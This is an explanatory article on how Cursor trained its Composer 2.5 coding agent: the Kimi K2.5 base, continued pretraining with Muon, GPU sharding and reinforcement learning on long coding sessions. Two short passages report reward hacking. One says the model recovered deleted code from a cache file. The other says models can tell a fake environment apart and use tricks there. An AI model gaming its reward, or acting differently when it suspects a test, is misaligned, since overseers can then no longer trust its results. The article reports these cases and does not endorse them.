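# Cursor's Composer 2.5 coding model: training, benchmark results, price and reception

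## What Composer 2.5 is and how it came about

Composer 2.5 is a language model for programming. Anysphere, a San Francisco company better known by the name of its product, Cursor, released it on 18 May 2026, the date of TestingCatalog's *Cursor released Composer 2.5 with up to 10x cost efficiency* (2026). Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can write code with an AI model or give it a whole task. It offers models from several companies, and Composer is the line that Anysphere trains itself. SpaceX has since bought the company, and the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

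Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company said the new model was better at sustained work on long tasks, followed complex instructions more reliably and was more pleasant to collaborate with. It also acknowledged that existing benchmarks do a poor job of capturing qualities like communication style. According to Cursor's forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, the company immediately made the model the default in its model picker at the same base price, and kept Composer 2 on the list.

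Cursor itself offered the model only through its own products: the desktop app, the web version, the command line, the phone app, and a kit for developers building their own agents on it. On 1 June 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added Composer 2.5 to Grok Build, then its separate coding tool for the command line. Tech Jack Solutions quotes the entry from xAI's release log, and Basenor's *xAI Launches Grok Composer 2.5 Inside Grok Build* gives the same date from xAI's post on X. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still described the model as "only available in Cursor" after the change of name, which was not quite accurate given the Grok Build release.

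### What a coding agent does

Composer 2.5 is a coding agent, a language model that works on a codebase in many steps, reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and Cursor bills users by the token. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's maximum input as 200,000 tokens.

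A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and context and carries out the actions it writes down. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has the fullest description of how this works at Cursor, though it covers the previous version. Composer 2 had tools to read and edit files, run shell commands, search the codebase by exact text or by meaning, and search the web.

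The Cursor researchers published a small bug report as an example of such a session. A program retries a failing job up to three times. The second and third attempts succeed, but the program still ends with an error message that all three failed. The developer describes the problem in two or three lines, points to a 35-line section of one file and to the logs from the running service, and asks for a fix.

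An agent might start by writing a request to open the file, which the harness opens and adds to the text the model reads. The harness does the same with the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The fault comes from esbuild, the tool that translates the code into an older form of JavaScript before it runs. One version of esbuild mistranslates a single declaration, so the error from a failed attempt carries over into the next attempt and comes up again even after that attempt has succeeded. The original code looks fine, so the agent has to look at the translated code as well to find the fault. It can then rewrite the line so that it no longer depends on the faulty translation, write a test, run it, and tell the developer what was wrong. Nearly all of the work is finding the cause, and the edit itself may be tiny.

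The whole sequence, from the developer's message to the last tool call, is called a rollout. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran part of the computing for Composer 2's training, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a typical rollout has about 50 turns. Harder tasks can take hundreds of actions.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training an existing base model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published with open weights, so anyone could download it. Most of what Cursor then added came through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the finished attempt, or rollout, a reward, and training adjusts the model toward the attempts that earned higher rewards. For Composer 2, the reward depended on whether the code was correct and succinct and followed good engineering practice.

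A model trained this way can earn the reward without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor found Composer 2.5 doing this during training. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model recovered part of the original code from a leftover cache file.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Processing a token uses about 32 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, so the model is much cheaper to run than its full size suggests.

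### Four versions in seven months

Cursor's first models were small and predicted how a programmer would finish a line. The company learned from this product, Cursor Tab, that developers often want the smartest model that is still fast enough to keep them in the flow of work, and it repeated this lesson when it moved on to agents. It tested a fast prototype agent, code-named Cheetah, and then released a smarter successor as Composer 1.

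Cursor released Composer 1 on 29 October 2025, together with version 2.0 of its editor, as Willison (2025) recorded the same day in *Composer*. In its own announcement, also titled *Composer*, Cursor mainly promoted the model's speed, which it put at four times that of similarly capable models. It acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both outperformed Composer 1 on Cursor's own benchmark. Composer 1 was a mixture-of-experts model that Cursor had specialized through reinforcement learning (RL), but the company would not say which base model it had started from. Willison noted this omission, and also that Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher who was answering questions online, replied to a direct question about the base model by talking about RL instead.

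Cursor announced Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, in a post that TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026) reproduced. It was the same pretrained model with 20 times as much RL, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Cursor also had the model reason in writing before acting, and reason longer on harder problems. Self-summarization, which Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* lists among the key features, was the addition that mattered most for later versions.

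Self-summarization lets Composer work on jobs that produce more tokens than the model can hold at once. Most harnesses shorten the record when it grows too long, by having a model summarize it or by dropping the oldest part, and the agent may lose something it needed. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes Cursor's alternative. When the text reaches a set length, the harness prompts Composer to summarize its own work so far, and the model continues from that summary. This also happens during training, where the reward for the finished task applies to the summaries written along the way. Summaries that omit a vital detail tend to lead to failed tasks, so training discourages them.

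Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) dates Composer 2 to 19 March 2026. For this model, Cursor added a long period of continued pretraining before RL, in which the base model learned to predict more text, mostly code. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia podcast that continued pretraining teaches a model about libraries and common patterns, but not how to tell correct code from incorrect code. He said RL then pushes the model toward correct code and teaches it to use Cursor's tools.

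Composer 2 was a large step up. On CursorBench, the private benchmark that Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions, it scored 61.3, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 38.0 for Composer 1. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credits the improvement to the continued pretraining. That may well be right, but the comparison cannot establish it. The RL had changed as well, and since Cursor had not named the base model behind Composer 1 and 1.5, outsiders could not tell what a change of base had contributed. (The launch post for Composer 2 did not name its base either. The technical report did.)

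Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved copy, that it had used for Composer 2, so the differences between the two models come from Cursor's own training. Cursor trained the new model for longer and on harder problems, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises generated from real codebases. It also added targeted textual feedback to the single reward given at the end of each rollout, or attempt at a task. This feedback corrects the model at the exact point where it went wrong.

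In the launch post, Cursor said it was also training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, the newer name for Musk's AI business. This model was being trained from scratch rather than built on Kimi, using ten times the total compute. On 8 July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it described as trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Why a reseller wanted its own model

Michael Truell and three fellow MIT students founded Cursor in early 2022 and released its editor in March 2023. For most of the company's history, the product relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Annualized revenue was $500 million in May 2025 and above $2 billion by February 2026, according to *Cursor's crossroads*, a *Fortune* profile (Garfinkle, 2026).

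In August 2025, *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that Cursor had negative gross margins, meaning that serving its customers cost more than they paid. Similar software companies usually have gross margins of 70% to 80%. The worst losses came from individual subscribers who used the product very heavily, and each new one added to the loss because Cursor had to pay Anthropic for their usage. These figures come from unnamed people who knew the accounts. Dotan also found that Cursor had about $1 billion in reserves and a small monthly cash burn, so it was in no immediate danger.

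Anthropic, one of Cursor's suppliers, was also a competitor. It had launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by the start of 2026 the agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. Cursor was in effect paying retail for models that its competitor got wholesale, as Garfinkle puts it, and Anthropic could set a price for Claude Code that Cursor could not reasonably match. Garfinkle presents Composer as Cursor's attempt to wean itself off its suppliers.

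A supplier can also cut off access to its models. Au Yeung (2025), in a *Wall Street Journal* profile, quoted the worry that a company such as Google might do this and build a rival to Cursor. In 2026, OpenAI announced that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. It later extended the access without naming a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The episode shows that the worry was sensible, but it is poor evidence of how OpenAI would have treated an independent Cursor, because by November Cursor belonged to SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with OpenAI.

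Cassano gave a more technical reason. A model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information, he argued, and a general model uses much of that capacity for things a programmer will never ask about. Cursor cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor, so a smaller and cheaper model that devotes all its capacity to that task should be able to match a bigger one. Training can also teach the model how best to use Cursor's tools, some of which are hard to describe in a prompt.

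His interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, pointed out that large general models had overtaken earlier small models specialized for coding. Cassano answered that the big laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are less general than they look, and that Cursor was also betting on scale, but with its data concentrated in one field. His answer is reasonable, though the storage drive is still only an analogy. Composer 2's scores show that specialized training can improve an open model substantially, but they don't establish that forgetting other subjects made room for the improvement.

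Cursor started from Kimi to save time. Cassano described the approach as working from the top down, since users would have waited much longer for anything useful if Cursor had first learned to pretrain a model. Constellation Research reported that Cursor built Composer 2 in nine months. Cursor also planned to keep selling its rivals' models. When Composer 2 came out, 80% of Cursor's users used at least two families of models, and Composer was the second most popular.

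### The primary documents

Cursor has written far more about Composer 2 than about Composer 2.5. The technical report on Composer 2 covers the data, training method, computing infrastructure and tests in detail, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* briefly introduces it. The main source for Composer 2.5 is the launch post, which briefly covers textual feedback, synthetic tasks and the software for large-scale training. The product page adds a table of benchmark scores and compares Cursor's share of the training compute with Moonshot's.

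Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base and released them only 60 days apart, so much of the method probably carried over. The Composer 2.5 launch post confirms only parts of it. The list of tools and the make-up of the reward, for example, come from the Composer 2 report alone. At least the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, did change. Cursor used AdamW for the continued pretraining of Composer 2 and Muon for Composer 2.5.

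## The base model and the continued pretraining on code

Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens before Cursor trained it further. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model's predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Moonshot then trained a nearly finished checkpoint of that model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, with extra weight on code, and lengthened the maximum input to 262,144 tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes these steps and the supervised training and RL that followed.

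Moonshot's published checkpoint had been through all of this. Cursor says it built on that open-source checkpoint, so it was apparently retraining a finished assistant that could already follow instructions and use tools. Continued pretraining usually starts from a model that has only learned to predict text.

Kimi K2.5 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 61 layers. Each layer works in two steps. In the first, called attention, each token draws information from the tokens before it through 64 "heads" that run in parallel. In the second step, 60 of the layers use a small router to pick 8 of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Multiplying that by 384 experts and 60 layers gives 1.01 trillion, so nearly 98% of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters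 are in the experts.

Moonshot chose these numbers partly to reduce the compute needed to train and run the model. In small-scale tests, a model with 8 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach a given accuracy as one with 48 times as many. Moonshot also used half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model of similar design. Doubling the heads had improved prediction by only about 1%, but with an input of 128,000 tokens it would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83%. Having fewer heads suits a coding agent, because its record of files and command output can grow very long.

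### How Cursor chose Kimi

For Composer 2, Cursor compared three open models: Kimi K2.5, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The appendix of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the results of three tests.

FreshBench measures knowledge of programming. Cursor based its questions on moments when earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web. In the state-tracking test, a model reconstructs a file after a long series of edits, and the score is the average number of characters it gets wrong. The last test measures how well a model predicts Cursor's private code, which the candidates should not have seen in training.

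| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi, citing its strong general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure. Kimi's 14-point lead over DeepSeek in programming knowledge is a fair argument for the choice. Cursor gave no efficiency figures, so outsiders can't judge how much efficiency affected the decision.

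Cursor deliberately ignored benchmarks of coding agents at this point, because RL can change a model's skill as an agent drastically. Its own scores bear this out. Before Cursor's training, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, below GLM-5's 42.7 and even below Composer 1. After the training it scored 61.3, as Composer 2. (GLM-5 might have improved as much, but Cursor reported no such run.)

Cursor used Kimi through a commercial partnership, which Moonshot confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor used the same checkpoint again for Composer 2.5 and published no new comparison of base models.

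### Continued pretraining in Composer 2

In continued pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next. The loss measures how far off the predictions are on average.

Cursor divided this stage of Composer 2 into three phases, using data that it describes only as a large mix dominated by code. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Longer sequences need more compute per token because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot had also done most of its training on short sequences. Cursor then trained for a shorter time on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Kimi K2.5 could already handle inputs of that length, so this phase probably served to preserve that ability after so much training on shorter text. The last phase was a short period of supervised fine-tuning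 on examples of selected coding tasks.

The training ran on NVIDIA B300 GPUs in MXFP8, an 8-bit number format that gives up some precision for speed. The loss on Cursor's own codebase fell log-linearly, so each doubling of the training reduced it by about the same amount.

Cursor also used this stage to make the finished model faster. It added layers that predict several tokens ahead, so the main model can check a batch of predictions at once instead of producing every token separately. Cursor trained these layers to reproduce the main model's probabilities. It began with a checkpoint from the middle of the run and trained the layers together with the rest of the model in the last two phases.

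Cursor used a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether better prediction of code makes a better agent. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. The researchers gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They then put each resulting model through supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset, followed by an identical RL run. Models with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. Rush concludes that better base knowledge "reliably" makes a better agent.

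That wording is strong for a result based on three data points from one small model. The comparison is clean because only the amount of pretraining differed, but with a fixed number of RL steps it can't show whether a model learns faster or ends up better. Cursor also did not rely on loss alone when comparing across base models. It picked Kimi even though DeepSeek V3.2's error on Cursor's code was 15% lower.

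Composer 2.5 also went through continued pretraining. Cursor confirms this in the launch post and names the optimizer, but doesn't give the phases, sequence lengths or number format. Composer 2.5's input limit of 200,000 tokens is consistent with another extension to 256,000, but doesn't prove there was one.

### From AdamW to Muon

For Composer 2.5, Cursor replaced the AdamW optimizer with Muon. At each training step, both optimizers use the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. AdamW updates each parameter separately, using the average of its recent gradients divided by their typical size. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together.

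*Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding up Muon, explains the method. Muon first accumulates recent gradients in a matrix M. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures the matrix's strength in that direction. The formula is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the singular values. Muon then orthogonalizes the update by keeping the directions and setting all the singular values to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.

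If M has two singular values, 0.9 and 0.1, a plain gradient step would change the parameters nine times as much in the first direction as in the second. Muon changes them equally in both, so a pattern that is weak in the gradient changes the model as much as a strong one.

Finding U and V exactly takes too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. The textbook version of this procedure, the Newton-Schulz iteration, repeats one line:

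X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

X starts as M, scaled down so that no singular value exceeds 1. In the product XXᵀX, the inner copies of U and V cancel, leaving UΣ³Vᵀ. Each round therefore preserves the directions and turns every singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

This formula is only an illustration, because Cursor has not published the polynomial it uses. Practical versions differ from the textbook formula because it raises small singular values too slowly, bringing 0.05 up to only 0.37 in five rounds. The default in PyTorch, a library for training models, is 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, which brings the same value to 0.76 in five rounds. The result doesn't settle at exactly 1, but Muon works well with a rough approximation.

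Cursor did not explain the switch. Moonshot had used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2 because, with the same compute and data, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW. But in a test model with 53 billion parameters trained with plain Muon, some attention scores quickly passed 1,000, which often makes training unstable. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights of any attention head whose scores exceed a limit, and named the result MuonClip. Cursor mentions only Muon, so it is unclear whether Cursor needed the extra step.

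One benefit may have been keeping the optimizer consistent with Moonshot's pretraining. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that changing optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning disrupts what a model has learned, though its experiments went from Adam, the method AdamW is based on, to Muon. Cursor made the opposite change for Composer 2, when it used AdamW to continue training a model that Moonshot had trained with Muon. It avoided that change in Composer 2.5's continued pretraining. Composer 2's RL used Adam, and Cursor has not said which optimizer it used for Composer 2.5's RL.

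The evidence on whether Muon leads to a better final model is mixed. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, with the largest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW performs better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. Both papers concern the optimizer used for the original pretraining, whereas Cursor continued training an existing model. Cursor also published no version of Composer 2.5 trained with AdamW, so the improvement over Composer 2 can't be credited to Muon.

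### Splitting the work across GPUs

Muon is harder than AdamW to run across many GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K2.5 takes up about 2 terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold. The usual solution, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), gives each GPU a slice of every matrix. AdamW can update a slice on its own because it treats each parameter separately, but Muon's Newton-Schulz step multiplies the matrix by itself, so it needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) points out that Moonshot's earlier distributed version of Muon had GPUs repeat some of each other's work.

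For Composer 2.5, Cursor had the GPUs exchange slices of matrices. If eight GPUs each hold one eighth of each of eight expert matrices, every GPU sends one slice to each of the others, so that each ends up with one complete matrix. Each GPU runs Newton-Schulz on its matrix, and a second exchange sends the slices back. No work is duplicated, and the result is the same as if one GPU had processed all the complete matrices. The GPUs process some matrices while others are in transit.

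Cursor used Newton-Schulz to orthogonalize the update for each attention head and each expert separately. Training software often stores all the heads of a layer in one large matrix. If Cursor had orthogonalized the update to that whole matrix, each head's update would have depended on the gradients of the other 63 heads.

The experts account for most of the computation. The model has roughly 69,000 expert matrices, three per expert. The standard five rounds would take nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for each update of the model, according to the formula in *Gram Newton-Schulz*. A GPU that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 50 seconds. Cursor reports that its optimizer step takes 0.2 seconds, which would require about 240 such GPUs, or fewer if it used a version of the procedure that needs fewer operations. Cursor doesn't say how long a full training step takes, but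 in other training set-ups Newton-Schulz takes 2% to 17% of the total time.

Cursor also uses different GPU layouts for expert and non-expert weights. It trains with hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), which keeps several copies of the model, splits each copy across a group of GPUs, and combines the gradients from all the copies. The non-expert weights make up about 2% of the model, so a small group can hold them, often within a single machine or rack, where data doesn't have to travel far. Cursor spreads the expert weights over much larger groups so more GPUs share the storage and the Muon computation.

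Separate layouts also reduce the minimum number of GPUs. Context parallelism divides a long sequence among GPUs. Cursor set it to 2, so each GPU in a pair handles half of the sequence. Expert parallelism divides the experts among GPUs. Cursor set it to 8, so each GPU handles 48 of a layer's 384 experts and the tokens routed to them. In a single fixed grid the two numbers multiply, and Cursor would need 16 GPUs. But the model uses context parallelism during attention and expert parallelism afterwards, so the same eight GPUs can work first as four pairs, each with a different sequence, and then as one group of eight.

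Composer 2's continued pretraining already used separate layouts and the same settings of 2 and 8, although Cursor's launch post presents this arrangement as part of the improvements in Composer 2.5. The new part was getting Muon to run efficiently with this arrangement.

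## Reinforcement learning on long coding sessions

RL follows continued pretraining, and Cursor has documented this stage in detail only for Composer 2, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. That is probably true of the main design, but Cursor has confirmed only that Composer 2.5's training used a reward for the entire rollout, more complex environments and harder tasks.

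### One training step

In each step of Composer 2's RL, Cursor sampled tasks, ran a group of rollouts on each, scored them and updated all of the model's parameters. The rollouts in a group started from the same request and codebase but diverged because the model picks each token partly at random.

The model attempted each task the same number of times, but Cursor didn't publish that number. Dzhulgakov mentioned 16 and 128 as examples in Sequoia Capital's podcast. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, so the model couldn't gain by memorizing a solution. Later in the run, Cursor chose hard tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the attempts.

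A reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, or from another language model acting as a judge. Huang asked her guests which reward signals Cursor uses, but they would not say.

A reward means little by itself, since 0.6 may be a poor result on an easy task and an excellent one on a hard task. Cursor therefore compared each rollout with the others in its group. The difference is the advantage:

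advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. Training makes the tokens in the first two rollouts more likely and those in the last two less likely, with the most weight on the best and worst rollouts. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

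This is a policy-gradient method. The policy is the model's rule for choosing its next token, and the gradient is the change to the parameters that would make a given token more likely. Training applies that change for each token the model wrote, multiplied by the rollout's advantage, so a negative advantage makes the token less likely.

GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Cursor dropped this step, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. Some invented numbers show the problem with it:

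| Group | Rewards | Advantages | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed results | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | +0.5, +0.3, −0.3, −0.5 | +1.21, +0.73, −0.73, −1.21 |
| All correct, one slightly untidy | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | +0.005, +0.005, +0.005, −0.015 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The division turns a very small penalty for a trivial flaw into one larger than the penalty for failing a task outright.

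GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −0.5, but one is 10,000 tokens long and the other 100,000, each token in the longer attempt gets a tenth of the penalty. This discourages long failures less than short ones. Cursor removed this division as well, and controlled length with a separate penalty in the reward.

Some developers also exclude rollouts that run past the maximum length. Cursor saw no benefit from this in small-scale tests and kept them in.

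### Training while rollouts are still running

A simulated session, or rollout, can last five or ten minutes, and some take much longer. The simplest approach is to alternate between running rollouts and training the model. According to Dzhulgakov, this would leave half the computing capacity idle. Cassano said Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, while the big laboratories have millions, so it had little capacity to waste.

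For Composer 2, Cursor had some GPUs continuously generate rollouts while others trained on the finished ones. The model therefore changed while a rollout was under way, so an older version wrote some of the tokens the current model learned from. The policy-gradient calculation works best when the current model produced those tokens. Dzhulgakov estimated the loss from this mismatch at perhaps a few percent, and said that keeping all the GPUs busy more than made up for it.

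Cursor reduced the delay by updating the weights during rollouts. The inference servers, which generate the model's text, paused briefly, loaded the new weights and continued the unfinished sessions. A long rollout might therefore start with an older version of the model and finish with a newer one.

Cursor trained the model in one large cluster and had to send each update to smaller clusters in the United States and Europe, where Fireworks AI ran inference. A training step took 5 to 15 minutes and produced about one terabyte of new weights. Each step changed the model only a little, so Cursor sent just the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes, and the receiving servers could rebuild the weights exactly from them. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and the servers paused for about 30 seconds to load the new weights.

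Separating inference from training also let Cursor use whatever GPUs were available. When few people were using Composer 1.5, Cursor moved some of that model's GPUs to rollouts for Composer 2.

### Small numerical errors

The trainer has to recompute the probability of each token in a rollout. The same model should give the same probability on the trainer as on the system that generated the rollout, but computers round decimal numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. These errors hardly affect ordinary use of a model, but they can ruin an RL run because RL learns from a much weaker signal.

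A mixture-of-experts model makes the problem worse. Kimi's router picks the experts with the highest scores, and a tiny difference in scores can change which expert is picked last. In Dzhulgakov's example, a token goes through expert 7 during the rollout but expert 9 during training. The trainer would then adjust an expert that played no part in the original choice.

Cursor's remedy was router replay. For every token and layer, the inference server recorded which experts it had used, and the trainer used the same ones. The router still calculated its own scores, so it could keep learning. When recorded experts scored implausibly low in the trainer, Cursor replaced them with the trainer's own choices. This reduced the largest mismatches.

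Cursor ran inference in a 4-bit number format for speed, so the trainer also had to use that format when it recomputed the probabilities. The standard version of this format, NVFP4, uses one scaling factor for a block of data covering many tokens. That let later tokens influence the values of earlier ones, and training became unstable, so Cursor gave each token its own factor. A faster, approximate method of division also made training fail after roughly a hundred steps.

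### Limiting how far the model drifts

RL can move a model far from its starting point while increasing its reward. To limit this, Cursor added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Calculating it exactly would require checking every text the model might write, so developers estimate it from the tokens the model generates.

Let q be the probability of a token under the distribution that produced it, p its probability under the distribution used for comparison, and r = p/q. Two common estimators are:

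k₁ = −log r

k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

k₁ and k₃ both give the right answer on average. Many open-source programs use k₃ because it varies less when the distributions are close. If r is 1.1, k₃ is about 0.005, while k₁ is about −0.095 and must be offset by the values from other tokens.

The advantage disappears when the distributions differ widely. If the model gives a token a probability of 1% and the comparison distribution gives it 50%, then r is 50, k₁ is −3.9 and k₃ is 45. A few such tokens can dominate the k₃ estimate. Cursor chose k₁ for Composer 2, accepting a little more noise when the distributions were close to avoid huge errors when they were far apart.

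### Summaries inside the rollout

Long tasks are hard for language models in general. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, note that models do well on short reasoning problems but get worse as the chain of steps grows. In RL there is the added problem of credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for the result. Composer 2's advantage was the same for every token in a rollout, so a failed session penalized its good decisions along with its bad ones. Over many rollouts the good decisions should come out ahead, but the signal is weak when a session has hundreds of actions. (For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at single steps.)

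Long sessions can also fill the context window, so Composer uses self-summarization to shorten it. Cassano and Rush explain that the model gets some space to think before it writes a summary. It then continues with a shorter context that contains the summary and a few other facts, such as the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The final reward applies to every token in such a session, including the summaries, so nobody has to define a good summary in advance. Cassano said a session could run to millions of tokens this way during RL, although the model can hold only 200,000 at once.

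Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned summary prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to keep, and produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. With self-summarization, Composer needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On hard software tasks, with summaries triggered at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, self-summarization halved the error caused by condensing the context.

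That is a large improvement, but it applies only to the errors that summarizing adds, so the model's overall failure rate fell by less. The test also forced summaries much earlier than a 200,000-token limit would require, and sessions that need fewer summaries would benefit less.

Cassano and Rush also describe a session in which an early research version of Composer had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated MIPS processor. The model worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. One summary listed the programs the model had built, the errors it had fixed and the location of the important files. It also recorded that the game still produced no images, with suggestions for what to check next. The model eventually solved the task.

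Cursor doesn't mention self-summarization in its launch post for Composer 2.5, but it says that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model's context limit is 200,000 tokens, so Cursor probably still condensed the context in some way.

### Copies of a developer's computer

Cassano said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and may then earn reward through tricks it would not use in production. This gave Cursor a strong reason to make the training environments realistic.

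Composer 2 worked in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from one another. Each could run a full development environment, including a web browser. Cassano said ordinary containers, a lighter form of isolation, don't work very well for this. To test a change to a database, for example, the agent needs the database running.

Cursor ran these machines on Anyrun, its internal platform for untrusted code, which also runs its cloud agents. RL needs many machines at once, and one Anyrun cluster could start more than 500 a second and manage hundreds of thousands. Anyrun could also save a running machine, including its memory, so Cursor could recover a long rollout after a failure without starting over. All internet traffic went through a proxy that enforced rules on what the agent could reach.

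Some of Composer's tools, such as searching a codebase by meaning, rely on Cursor's servers. Cursor therefore ran a shadow copy of its production backend, so the agent could use the same tools as in the real product without touching the live service. Cursor deliberately made this setup differ from production in a few ways, such as sometimes checking the agent's tool calls more strictly to teach the model to be precise.

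### Earlier models set up the tasks

Cassano said Cursor doesn't buy environments from outside vendors because GitHub already holds a huge supply of code. But a downloaded project rarely runs straight away. It may need specific versions of other software, a database or a login. If the setup is broken, the agent spends its rollout repairing it, and the task may be impossible.

Cursor automated environment setup with a system it calls autoinstall. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, by Jain, Warner and Zhai, describes how Composer 1.5 prepared environments for Composer 2. One agent explored the project and proposed ten commands that should work after a correct setup, with a description of what each should print. A separate agent received three of the commands and tried to get them running. Autoinstall checked the output against the descriptions. If the commands failed, the setup stage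 started again, and after five failures Cursor discarded the environment.

When files or services were missing, the agents created placeholder images, fake database tables and stand-ins for cloud storage. In a trial on Celo, a large blockchain project, the agent found that it also needed to install a related project, Foundry, and looked up the instructions online. It failed to start a small test application on its first try, but got it running on the second by creating a mock user.

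This method can prepare far more projects than engineers could set up by hand, but the check is fairly light. A project with a fake database may pass three commands and still behave differently from one with a real database. The method also discards projects that Composer 1.5 could not install, so the remaining tasks probably lean toward simpler setups.

Jain and colleagues expected Composer 2 to do this job better than Composer 1.5 because it scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 47.9% for Composer 1.5. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, including setting up software. Cursor has not said whether Composer 2 prepared the environments for Composer 2.5.

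### Did RL teach Composer 2 anything new?

Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. In that case, RL would raise the model's average score but do little to improve its best result over many attempts. The best result might even get worse if the model stopped trying different approaches.

During Composer 2's RL, Cursor tracked two measures on CursorBench and other tasks held out of training. These were the average score, which is the expected result of one attempt, and best-of-K, which is the best result from K attempts at the same task. Both rose steadily. Rush took this to suggest that the model was learning new ways to solve tasks rather than just concentrating on known ones.

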